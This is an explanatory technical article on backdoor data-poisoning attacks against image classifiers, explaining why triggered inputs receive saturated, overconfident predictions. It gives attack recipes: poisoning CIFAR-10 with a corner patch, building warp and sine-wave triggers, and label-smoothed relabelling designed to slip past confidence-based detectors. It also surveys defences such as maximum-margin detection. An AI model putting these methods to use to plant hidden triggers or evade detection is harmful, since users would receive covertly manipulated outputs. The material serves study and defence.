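# Why backdoor triggers produce saturated, overconfident predictions in neural classifiers

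## Backdoored classifiers and how their confidence is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "truck" or "bird". Most current classifiers are neural networks, layered functions whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are learned from labelled examples. In a backdoor attack, someone interferes with training so that the classifier behaves normally on ordinary pictures but returns a class the attacker chose, the target class, whenever a picture carries a secret pattern or alteration, the trigger. The attack goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, which considers a customer who outsources training to a dishonest contractor. In much of the later work, the attacker only slips some altered pictures into a training set that other people assemble.

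When a trigger is present, a backdoored classifier often assigns a probability close to one to the wrong class, even though almost everything else in the image fits another class. In an early example, Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Explaining such a result requires knowing how the backdoor got into the network and which of several quantities researchers mean by "confidence".

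### Planting a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class and 10,000 test images in total. Suppose an attacker chooses "bird" as the target class and a 3×3 black-and-white square in the corner as the trigger. The attacker picks 75 training images of other things (trucks, frogs, ships), pastes the square over the corner of each, changes the labels to "bird" and puts the images back. The true class of an altered image, such as truck, is its source class. Someone else then trains a network on the whole collection in the ordinary way. In the 75 altered images, the label contradicts the visible object, and only the square reliably predicts the label.

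In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran this attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the 50,000 training images, were enough to make it very effective. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. Some authors calculate it over the whole training set and others over a single class, so it is easy to misread. The same 75 images would make up 1.5% of one CIFAR-10 class. Some attackers also replace images with triggered versions, while others, such as Gu and colleagues, keep the originals and add triggered copies.

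Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the classifier gets right, and a good attack leaves it where it was. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the classifier puts in the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f is the classifier, T adds the trigger to image x, y is the true class and t the target class. The condition y ≠ t removes the 1,000 bird photographs from the test and leaves 9,000 others. Without it, a classifier that ignored the square completely would still score around 10%, just by recognising birds.

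A backdoored classifier can have both a high attack success rate and high accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger and all 90 possible pairs of source and target digits. The backdoored networks missed the target on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, so a customer who tested only on clean images would not have noticed the attack.

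ASR normally counts a triggered truck classified as "bird" as a success whether the probability of "bird" is 0.45 or 0.9996. Some papers do take probability into account, which matters when comparing results between papers. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) attacked face-recognition systems, which often reject uncertain matches, and accepted a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.85. A high ASR in those experiments therefore implies fairly high confidence. *DeBackdoor* (2025) partly accounts for probability by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function of the gap between the target class's probability and the largest other probability. With a well-chosen steepness, this smooth score has a correlation of 0.9998 with ordinary ASR, so it adds little information about how confident the successes were.

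### What the trigger does to the image

The corner square is one of many triggers. In the formulas below, x is the original image as an array of pixel values, x̃ is the image with the trigger applied, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

Patch replacement overwrites part of the image:

x̃ = (1 − w) ⊙ x + w ⊙ u

Here u contains the patch, and w is a mask that equals one on the pixels the patch covers and zero elsewhere. Gu's Post-it note is a physical version of such a patch.

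An additive trigger leaves the original pixels in place and shifts their values:

x̃ = clip(x + v)

The pattern v is usually faint and may cover the whole image. The "clip" operation keeps pixel values within the allowed range. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added a horizontal sine wave to images of traffic signs, with v = Δ sin(2πjf/n) in column j of an image n columns wide. They set the strength Δ to 20, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and the frequency f to 6. The stripes are almost invisible. For MNIST digits, which have a plain dark background, they used a gradually brightening ramp instead.

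Blending mixes the image with a second picture:

x̃ = (1 − α)x + αu

The factor α lies between zero and one. Chen and colleagues blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. They pointed out that α can differ between training and test time. A small value in training hides the pattern from anyone who inspects the data, and a larger one at test time raises the success rate. Any confidence figure for a blended attack therefore depends on the test-time α as well as on the training. If a mask restricts the blending to one region and α equals one there, the formula reduces to patch replacement.

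A warping trigger slightly moves an image's existing pixels instead of adding a pattern. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) defines the warped image as x̃ = W(x, F), where F is a field of small displacements. Each pixel of the warped image takes its colour from the displaced position in the original. To build F, the attacker draws random two-dimensional displacements on a coarse 4×4 grid, rescales them to an average size of 0.5, interpolates them smoothly up to the full image size, and clips the field so that no pixel comes from outside the frame. The attacker uses the same F for every image.

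Nguyen and Tran warped 10% of the training images and relabelled them. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 94.15% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 99.55%. They also needed control over the training, which an attacker who only poisons data may not have. At first the network learned incidental pixel-level artefacts of the warping, so they applied a randomly disturbed warp to another 20% of the images and kept the true labels. This "noise mode" forced the network to respond to the chosen warping field.

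These are the classic forms, and recent work still uses them. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) sorts triggers into patches, blends and "dynamic" triggers that depend on the input. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) uses the BadNets patch as its representative local attack and the blended image as its representative global attack.

### Clean labels are a separate matter

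Attacks differ in how they treat labels as well as in how they alter images. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class, as with the 75 images relabeled "bird". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct and a human inspector finds no mislabeled images, such as a truck labeled "bird".

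"Clean-label" therefore describes how the poisoned examples are labelled, not the kind of trigger, although lists of attacks often place it alongside patches, additive patterns, blends and warps. Barni and colleagues used a sine wave, which is an additive trigger, in a clean-label attack. Turner and colleagues used a corner patch with clean labels, and in some runs they made it fainter by adding to or subtracting from the pixels under it, which made it an additive trigger as well. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts 20 attacks by several properties of the trigger and, in a separate column, by the type of label. The names for triggers also vary between sources, and *BackdoorBench* classes patch replacement and blending as "additive" and only attacks such as warping as "non-additive".

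Clean labels make the attack harder because a network can recognise a correctly labelled bird from its feathers without relying much on the square patch. When Turner and colleagues only pasted the patch on images of the target class, the attack failed for nearly every class. Even with 25% of the class poisoned, only one target class exceeded 50% ASR. The attack worked once they slightly distorted the images before adding the patch, to make the objects in them harder to recognise. With 75 such images, it exceeded 50% ASR for half the classes.

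Barni and colleagues changed the images only by adding the trigger, but they had to poison 20 to 40% of the target class. MNIST has ten classes of about equal size, so 30% of one class is about 3% of the training set. The later clean-label attack *Narcissus* (2022) needs 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. Whether these attacks also differ in the confidence they produce depends on which quantity is measured.

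### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the prediction's confidence. Whether a given confidence is too high depends on the label against which one judges it.

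Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the output probabilities, so a single logit of 12 is uninformative without the others. The margin avoids this problem by subtracting the largest logit among the other classes from a given class's logit. It is positive exactly when the given class has the highest logit. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, summarizes all the class probabilities in one number. It is zero when a single class has all the probability and ln 10, about 2.30, when ten classes share it equally.

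During training, the usual penalty on an example is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. For a poisoned truck, the label is "bird". The loss approaches zero as p approaches one, but never reaches zero. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) therefore notes that after an ordinary classifier gets almost all its training images right, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. One easy way is to multiply every logit by the same number above one, which, as *CUBA* (2025) explains, raises the confidence without changing the predicted class.

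Margin and confidence behave differently. If a classifier has ten classes and the nine losing logits are equal, a margin of m gives a confidence of 1/(1 + 9e^(−m)).

| Margin | Confidence | Entropy | Loss, if the predicted class is the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0045 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.0000004 | 0.00000002 |

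For a given margin, confidence is lowest when all the losing logits are equal. If one rival class stands out and the other eight are negligible, a margin of 5 gives a confidence of about 0.993 instead of 0.94.

Raising the margin from 2 to 3 adds 0.24 to the confidence, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds less than 0.0003. Confidence is saturated when it is so close to one that a larger margin barely changes it. Two saturated predictions can therefore have very different margins, and in the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, the confidence in the last row rounds to exactly 1. Entropy and loss also level off as the margin grows.

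This problem arises in practice because clean images also produce saturated probabilities. Nguyen and Tran displayed their test images on a screen, photographed them with a phone and reported the network's output for one pair. The network classified the clean photograph as an automobile and the warped one as an airplane, both with a confidence above 0.999. Nobody could tell from the probabilities alone which prediction came from the backdoor. Researchers who want to know whether a trigger has an unusually strong effect therefore also measure logits.

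### Three measurements under one name

Reports that backdoored classifiers are "highly confident" rest on at least three different measurements.

One measure is the confidence on poisoned training images, which are the ones the attacker altered. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Matters*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch trigger and gradually raised the poisoning rate. By the time the attack success rate (ASR) reached 85%, the average confidence was 0.95 on the poisoned training images and 0.92 on the clean training images of the target class. The gap is small, about half a unit of logit margin if every image had its group's average confidence and the nine losing logits were equal. An average of 0.95 is also too low to count as saturation. The network had trained on these same images and labels, so the figures measure how well it fitted them and don't show how confident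 it is on new images.

To measure confidence on triggered test images, an evaluator adds the trigger to images the network has never seen and records the probability of the predicted class. This is the quantity that matters to a user of the classifier. The Post-it stop sign and the warped automobile are both examples, though each is a single photograph. Measuring it at scale requires the trigger, which the attacker knows but a defender generally does not.

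A defender without the trigger can still search for the maximum margin, the largest margin that any permissible input can produce for a given class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, define it for class c as

max over x of [ z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x) ]

where x ranges over every array of legal pixel values, including static that no camera would ever record. Their method starts from random noise, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the margin, and pulls any pixel that leaves the legal range back into it. They do this from 30 random starting points per class and keep the best result. The procedure needs no photographs and no guess about the form of the trigger. It yields one number per class, and a class whose number stands far above the rest is the suspected target.

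Detectors from 2025 and 2026 add variants that are easy to confuse with these. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) compares the maximal confidence of each class instead of its margin, so saturation affects the measure again. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) keeps the maximum margin, adds a version that maximises the logit alone, and uses clean images when the defender has some. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds artificial feature vectors, rather than images, into the final part of the network and averages the probability that each class receives.

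A triggered photograph is itself a permissible input, so the true maximum margin of the target class is at least as large as its margin on any triggered photograph. (The search may stop short of the true maximum, since it climbs to the nearest peak from each starting point.) But the input that maximises the "bird" margin may contain no black-and-white square and resemble no recognisable object, so its margin is not a measure of how confident the classifier will be when someone pastes the square on a truck.

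## Overconfident about which label

Whether a prediction on a triggered image is overconfident depends on whether it is compared with the image's true class or the attacker's target class. Suppose the backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier labels a truck with a black-and-white square in the corner "bird", with a confidence of 0.99. Most people would call that overconfident because the picture shows a truck. Measured against the target class, 0.99 may be exactly right, because every training image with the square was labeled "bird".

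### Calibration against two labels

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means

Pr[ ŷ = y | p̂ = p ] = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where ŷ is the predicted class, p̂ its confidence and y the label. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because few predictions share precisely the same confidence. The usual approximation is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

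ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the fraction of those predictions that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

Suppose the square is added to each of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images that do not show birds, the ASR is 99%, and every prediction has a confidence of 0.99. All 9,000 predictions then fall in the same bin. Of these, 8,910 match the attacker's label, so accuracy against that label is 0.99, the same as the confidence, and the ECE is zero. Those 8,910 predictions are all wrong when scored against the true class. Even if the classifier gets the remaining 90 images right, its accuracy on the true classes is 0.01 and its ECE is 0.98.

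Whether the classifier is overconfident depends on both ASR and confidence. The table shows confidence minus accuracy for other combinations of the two, assuming that the classifier predicts the true class whenever the attack fails.

| ASR | Confidence of every prediction | Gap against the attacker's label | Gap against the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0 | +0.98 |
| 85% | 0.99 | +0.14 | +0.84 |
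| 95% | 0.60 | −0.35 | +0.55 |

In the last row, the classifier is underconfident when scored against the attacker's label and overconfident when scored against the true one. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that ECE does not show whether a calibration error comes from too much confidence or too little, so ECE alone would hide this difference.

Tests of backdoor attacks normally score predictions against the attacker's label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a triggered test set in which every image has the target label. A user of the classifier cares about the true class, but an ordinary calibration test is unlikely to expose the overconfidence on triggered images, because even if they made up 1% of the test set, they would add only about 0.01 to the expected calibration error (ECE) of an otherwise calibrated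 classifier.

### The label-frequency argument

The simplest explanation for the near-certainty is that the training labels leave no room for doubt. It has three premises:

1. In a dirty-label attack, every training image with the trigger has the target label.
2. A model minimises its expected cross-entropy by giving each label a probability equal to that label's frequency among inputs with the same evidence.
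3. The trained network treats the trigger as the decisive evidence, and training brings it close to that minimum.

If all three hold, the network gives the target class a probability close to one whenever the trigger appears.

The premise that training examples with the trigger carry the target label is true almost by definition. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which concerns speech models, writes the relabelling step as p(l′) = 1, where l′ is the target label. An ordinary photograph might contain the trigger by chance and keep its own label, but this must be very rare when the trigger is a particular black-and-white square in a particular corner.

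The premise about cross-entropy is a standard mathematical result. Losses with this property are called proper, and *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) lists cross-entropy among them. But the result describes the best possible predictor, and a network trained on a finite set of images may differ from it.

The third premise is therefore the weak one. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) concludes that minimising a proper loss often, but not always, gives calibrated networks. The newest networks it considers are well calibrated, but the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were mostly overconfident. The same fault in a backdoored network would strengthen the effect. The labels alone also do not determine whether the network treats the trigger as decisive when the rest of the picture shows a truck.

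### Relabelling only some of the images

One way to test the argument is to weaken its first premise. Suppose the attacker adds the square to many trucks but relabels only a share q of them as "bird" and leaves the others as "truck". Consider a very simple model that sees only the square and chooses between these two classes. If it gives "bird" the probability p, its expected loss is

L = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

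Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q, so the optimal confidence equals the share of relabelled images (for q above one half). With two classes, softmax gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the logit of "bird" minus the logit of "truck". The optimal logit difference is therefore

m = ln( q / (1 − q) )

| Share relabelled, q | Optimal confidence | Optimal logit difference | Lowest possible loss |
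|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.0079 |
| 1 | 1 | unbounded | 0 (never reached) |

Rewriting the loss in terms of m shows why the last row differs from the others:

L = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − q)m

The first term shrinks as m grows. The second is the loss on the trucks that kept their label, and it grows with m because the model becomes more confidently wrong about them. At q = 0.9, raising m from 2.2 to 10 triples the total loss, from 0.33 to 1.00. At q = 1 the second term vanishes, and raising m always lowers the loss a little. If even one of 75 triggered images stayed a "truck", the loss would be lowest at m = ln 74, or about 4.3.

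At q = 1, the labels determine the confidence but not the margin m. In this simple model, with a constant step size, each additional unit of m takes about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before. The final margin depends on how long training lasts and on anything that limits the size of the weights.

A real network receives the rest of the truck image as well as the trigger. If the attacker chose at random which trucks to relabel, the best prediction for a new triggered truck is still q for "bird", 1 − q for "truck" and 0 for the other eight classes. But a large network can also memorise the label of each training truck, which lets it predict the label of every training image with high confidence.

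Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, studied a similar case without a backdoor. They sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, relabelled 30% of the cats as objects and trained a network until it fitted every training label. The optimal classifier would still label every cat an animal, since 70% of cats had that label. Their network instead classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, with little effect on other animals. It behaved as if it drew each cat's label at random in the training proportions. Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the predicted classes, not the softmax probabilities. If a backdoored network behaved the same way at q = 0.9, it could have a 90% ASR while still assigning close to 100% probability to each predicted class.

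### The label-smoothed attack

Some attackers have a reason to set q below one, because many detectors look for unusually confident predictions. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) relabels each triggered image with a probability chosen to leave the target class only slightly ahead of the others. An attacker who controls only the data has to give each image a single label, so soft labels such as "60% bird, 40% truck" are not available, but random relabelling has the same effect on average.

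The probability varies from image to image. Let α be the probability that a clean classifier already gives to the target class, and β the probability the attacker wants after the trigger is added. If the attacker relabels with probability r, Peng and colleagues show that on average

β = α + (1 − α)r

With β capped at 0.6, an image that looks nothing like the target class (α = 0) needs r = 0.6, while an image already on the borderline (α = 0.5) needs r = 0.2. In the thought experiment's formula, β = 0.6 corresponds to a logit difference of only 0.4.

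Peng and colleagues tried this on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a traffic-sign dataset and a face dataset, using corner patches, sine waves and warps as triggers. For each kind of trigger, they planted four versions, such as a patch in each corner, and poisoned 1% of the training set with each version. For comparison, they ran ordinary dirty-label attacks with one trigger and 4% poisoning. When one of the four triggers was present at test time, the average probability of the target class was about 50% in most cases, compared with close to 100% in every ordinary attack.

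This is the best evidence for the label-frequency argument, because the triggers were of the same kinds and the main change was in the labels, but it has two gaps. First, an average near 50% could mean that every image got about 0.5, as the simple model predicts, or that about half got nearly one and half nearly zero, as Nakkiran and Bansal's result might suggest. Second, the high success rates that Peng and colleagues report come from a different test, with all four triggers on the image at once. On CIFAR-10 these rates were 98.8% for patches, 94.3% for sine waves and 100% for warps. Adding triggers also raises the probability of the target class, so these rates aren't comparable with the 50% figure.

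Their formula for k simultaneous triggers treats them as independent chances of relabelling, replacing r with 1 − (1 − r)^k. For α = 0 and r = 0.6, the predicted probability rises from 0.6 with one trigger to 0.84 with two and 0.97 with four. But each trigger went on a separate random 1% of the images, so very few training images can have carried two, and the labels contain little information about how a network should combine triggers.

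If the trigger always appears with the same label in the training data, a network is right to predict that label when given the trigger again. It is therefore misleading to call the near-100% probabilities of ordinary attacks severe overfitting, as Peng and colleagues do, when the predictions are judged against the attacker's label.

A trigger can produce uncertainty as easily as confidence if the training objective rewards uncertainty. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a language model so that a trigger in a multiple-choice question pushes the answer probabilities towards equality, while the original answer stays slightly ahead. This attacker controls the loss function as well as the data.

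### Clean labels give less reason to learn the trigger

In a clean-label attack, every training image with the trigger also has the target label. A model given only the square would therefore be trained with q = 1 and become just as certain as under a dirty-label attack. But the bird itself already supports the label, so learning the square reduces the training loss less.

Under cross-entropy loss, the upward push on the logit of a training image's label is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that label. If the network already gives a real bird 0.98 for "bird", the push is 0.02, whereas a truck relabelled "bird" that gets 0.01 produces a push of 0.99, about fifty times as strong. Clean labels therefore weaken the push but don't remove it. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached an attack success rate of 95.7% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled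 images.

Turner and colleagues checked this explanation by tracking the training loss in their attack with distorted images. The poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, and often much lower, but the loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to fit them. When they poisoned every image of the target class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the entire class when the trigger was absent.

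The label-frequency argument is also incomplete for clean-label attacks. A clean-label training set contains no trucks with squares, so the model has no label frequency to match for them, whereas in a dirty-label set they are all labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues saw the effect of this when they added random noise to the poisoned images before applying the trigger. A little noise usually made the attack stronger, but a lot made it fail. Their explanation is that the model can fit an image with no recognisable object using only a weak link between trigger and label, and a clearly visible truck outweighs that link at test time.

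### Clean images have consistent labels too

The label-frequency argument explains why a triggered image should get a confidence near one, but not why that confidence should be higher than for a clean image. Practically every training photograph of a truck has the label "truck", so for a network that recognises trucks, the label frequency is also close to one and the optimal margin is just as unbounded. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, was much higher than its accuracy, even without a backdoor.

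Measurements on training data fit this. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang and colleagues found only a small gap in confidence between poisoned images and clean ones of the target class, two groups with equally consistent labels. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) even reports that a backdoored language model judging film reviews gave its top answer a higher probability on clean inputs than on poisoned ones.

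A classifier can be more confident on new triggered images than on new clean ones without being miscalibrated. If it labels 94% of clean test images correctly, its average confidence on them should be 0.94. If the trigger works 99% of the time, average confidence on triggered images should be 0.99, judged by the attacker's label. The square is then easier to recognise than a truck, perhaps because it looks the same in every image.

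## Why the trigger outweighs the rest of the image

When a nine-pixel square is added to the corner of a truck photo, the wheels, the cab and the road still support the label "truck". A backdoored classifier can only predict "bird" with near-certainty if the square outweighs everything else in the image. This is an unexplained assumption in the label-frequency argument. The usual explanations start from two properties of triggers: a trigger is a simple feature, and it looks nearly the same in every image that contains it.

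### Shortcuts and simple features

A shortcut is a simple feature that predicts the training label and that a model uses instead of the intended evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Both features predicted the label in the training data, so nothing in that data indicated that shape was the intended one.

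Training only rewards a classifier for telling the classes apart, so it can rely on any feature that does so consistently. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, and some classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that performed surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

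*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a trigger as a shortcut of this kind, except that an attacker supplies both the feature and its correlation with the label.

The comparison fits clean-label attacks better than dirty-label ones. Grass and cow indicate the same label, as do the square and the bird in a clean-label attack. In a dirty-label attack, the square and the truck indicate different labels, and the training image carries the square's. A network can fit such an image either by letting the square override the truck or by memorising that truck as an exception. The labels therefore already favour the trigger over the object. Simplicity helps explain why the network learns one general rule about the square instead of 75 separate exceptions.

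Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when more complicated ones would work as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by measuring a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, and four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

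They then built images with a simple half and a complex half. For one class, they placed a handwritten 0 above a CIFAR-10 automobile, and for the other, a handwritten 1 above a truck. GoogLeNet, a standard network, could predict the label from the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. Four types of network trained on the stacked images all reached 100% accuracy.

To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with a random one, which broke its connection with the label. Replacing the digits scrambled the logits, but replacing the vehicles left their distribution essentially unchanged, even though about half of the images then combined a digit from one class with a vehicle from the other. The networks were about as confident on these mismatched images as on matched ones, which closely resembles a backdoored classifier's response to a truck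 with a square on it.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. They gave small networks a simple feature that could predict at most 95% of the labels and several complex features that could each predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, in which training makes the weights on the simple feature roughly √d times as large as those on the complex one.

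A backdoored network cannot rely on a single feature as heavily as a network trained on the stacked images. Every stacked image contained a digit, but most images in a poisoned training set contain no trigger, and the network needs features such as wheels and feathers to classify them. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes networks that effectively forget complex features when simple ones are enough to classify the whole training set. Backdoored networks keep their accuracy on clean images, so they have not forgotten the complex features. The stacked images are therefore better evidence of which feature dominates when both are present than of which features a backdoored network learns.

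Simplicity bias also depends on the network's activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeated the experiment with combined MNIST and CIFAR images using different activation functions. Networks with the widely used ReLU function relied mostly on the digits, but functions learned for the purpose could make a network rely on either part of the image. Training by gradient descent therefore does not always produce simplicity bias, although common networks have a strong tendency towards it.

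### How little of the trigger a network needs

A trigger that covers the whole image, such as a sine wave or a warp, may not look simple to a person. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, measured how simple such triggers are for the network. For each image x, they searched for a mask m, with a value between zero and one at every pixel, that minimises

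‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + a‖m‖₁ + b·TV(m), where x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

Here f gives the network's logits or its last internal features, and δ is random noise that replaces whatever the mask removes. The first term keeps the output the same, the second makes the mask small, and the third makes it smooth. The constants a and b balance the three terms. The result is a small part of the image that is enough to reproduce the network's output.

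Huang and colleagues planted 11 kinds of trigger in CIFAR-10 classifiers by poisoning 5% of the whole training set. The mask kept a large area around the main object in clean images but much less of triggered images, even though eight of the 11 triggers altered the entire image. For the three triggers made of small patches or scattered pixels, the mask picked out the trigger itself.

They then reduced each full-image trigger to the parts the mask had kept, about 40% of the image, and restored the original pixels everywhere else in the poisoned training images. Networks trained on these reduced triggers still responded to the full triggers at test time, with little or no loss in ASR. ASR rose slightly for the sine wave and the warp.

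The masks have to preserve the logits or the features that determine them, so they are relevant to confidence as well as to the predicted class. A small part of the trigger produces almost the same output as the full image, even when noise replaces nearly everything else.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses the trigger's simplicity to defend against backdoors by adding a shallow branch to the network during training. The shallow branch fits the trigger sooner than the deep one, so there is little training pressure on the deep branch to learn it.

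### Filters and neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that detect the trigger. They pictured a backdoor as two networks side by side, one that classifies the object and one that checks for the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker who cannot change the network's design has to fit both functions into the same weights.

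BadNets (Gu et al., 2017) reports trigger detectors in the first layer of its networks for handwritten digits. That layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that respond strongly wherever the image matches them, and some filters appeared to recognise only the trigger's bright pixels.

Their traffic-sign networks had no such filters. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to combine several layers to detect the trigger. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not change the average activity of the other neurons. The network still seems to represent the features of the original sign at that layer, and the trigger adds a signal that later layers weigh more heavily.

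To test whether these neurons mattered, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into them and then retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish traffic signs. Without the multiplication, the new network classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. This fell to 45.1% with a factor of 20 and to 30.8% with a factor of 100. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3% and 59.4%, so the multiplication did some general damage, but the drop was about twice as large on triggered signs. They did not report confidence for this test.

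### The same pattern every time

In *MM-BD*, their paper on the maximum margin, Wang and colleagues attribute the trigger's influence partly to its simplicity, but they emphasise its uniformity. Photographs of birds vary in species, pose, distance and light, while the attacker pastes the same square onto every poisoned image. In their account, this makes the trigger easy to learn from a few examples and allows it to override the features of the source class. They also argue that the repetition causes a kind of overfitting, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others.

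Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional example. Each of three classes is a mixture of many small clusters, which imitates the variety of natural images. They generated 500 training points per class and added either 10 or 100 poisoned points labelled as class 3, about 0.7% or 6% of the training set. They then trained a network with three hidden layers on each of the two training sets.

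| Poisoned points | Accuracy on clean test points | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 91% | 92% |
| 100 | about 91% | 99% |

In both networks, class 3 had a much larger maximum margin than the other classes, and the difference was clearer with 100 poisoned points. The inputs had only two coordinates, so the effect is not specific to images.

With ten poisoned points to learn from, the network did about as well on new triggered points as it did on new clean ones with 500 ordinary points per class. This supports the claim that a uniform pattern is easy to learn. It is weaker evidence about what causes the large margin, because Wang and colleagues did not vary the trigger's uniformity while keeping everything else the same.

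Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 show that the uniformity need not be visible in the pixels. In an input-aware attack, a second network generates a different trigger for each image. Their maximum-margin detector still identified eight of ten classifiers backdoored this way, and all ten backdoored with a warping trigger. The researchers suggest that these triggers produce similar features inside the network even though their pixels differ.

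### What the linear argument proves

Wang and colleagues support their explanation with a short derivation for a linear model, in which the logit of class c is z_c(x) = w_c · x. Let s be the source class, t the target class and v an additive trigger. Suppose that training gives every image, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least τ for its own label. For a clean truck x, this means

(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

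The attacker adds the trigger to the same truck and labels it "bird", so for the poisoned copy

(w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger must first cancel the truck's lead of τ and then create an equal lead for "bird". With τ = 5, it has to add at least 10 to the difference between the two logits. The same 10 applies to any image in a linear model, which gives these guarantees:

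| Image | "Bird" logit minus "truck" logit |
|---|---|
| Clean truck | at most −5 |
| Truck with the trigger | at least 5 |
| Clean bird | at least 5 |
| Bird with the trigger | at least 15 |

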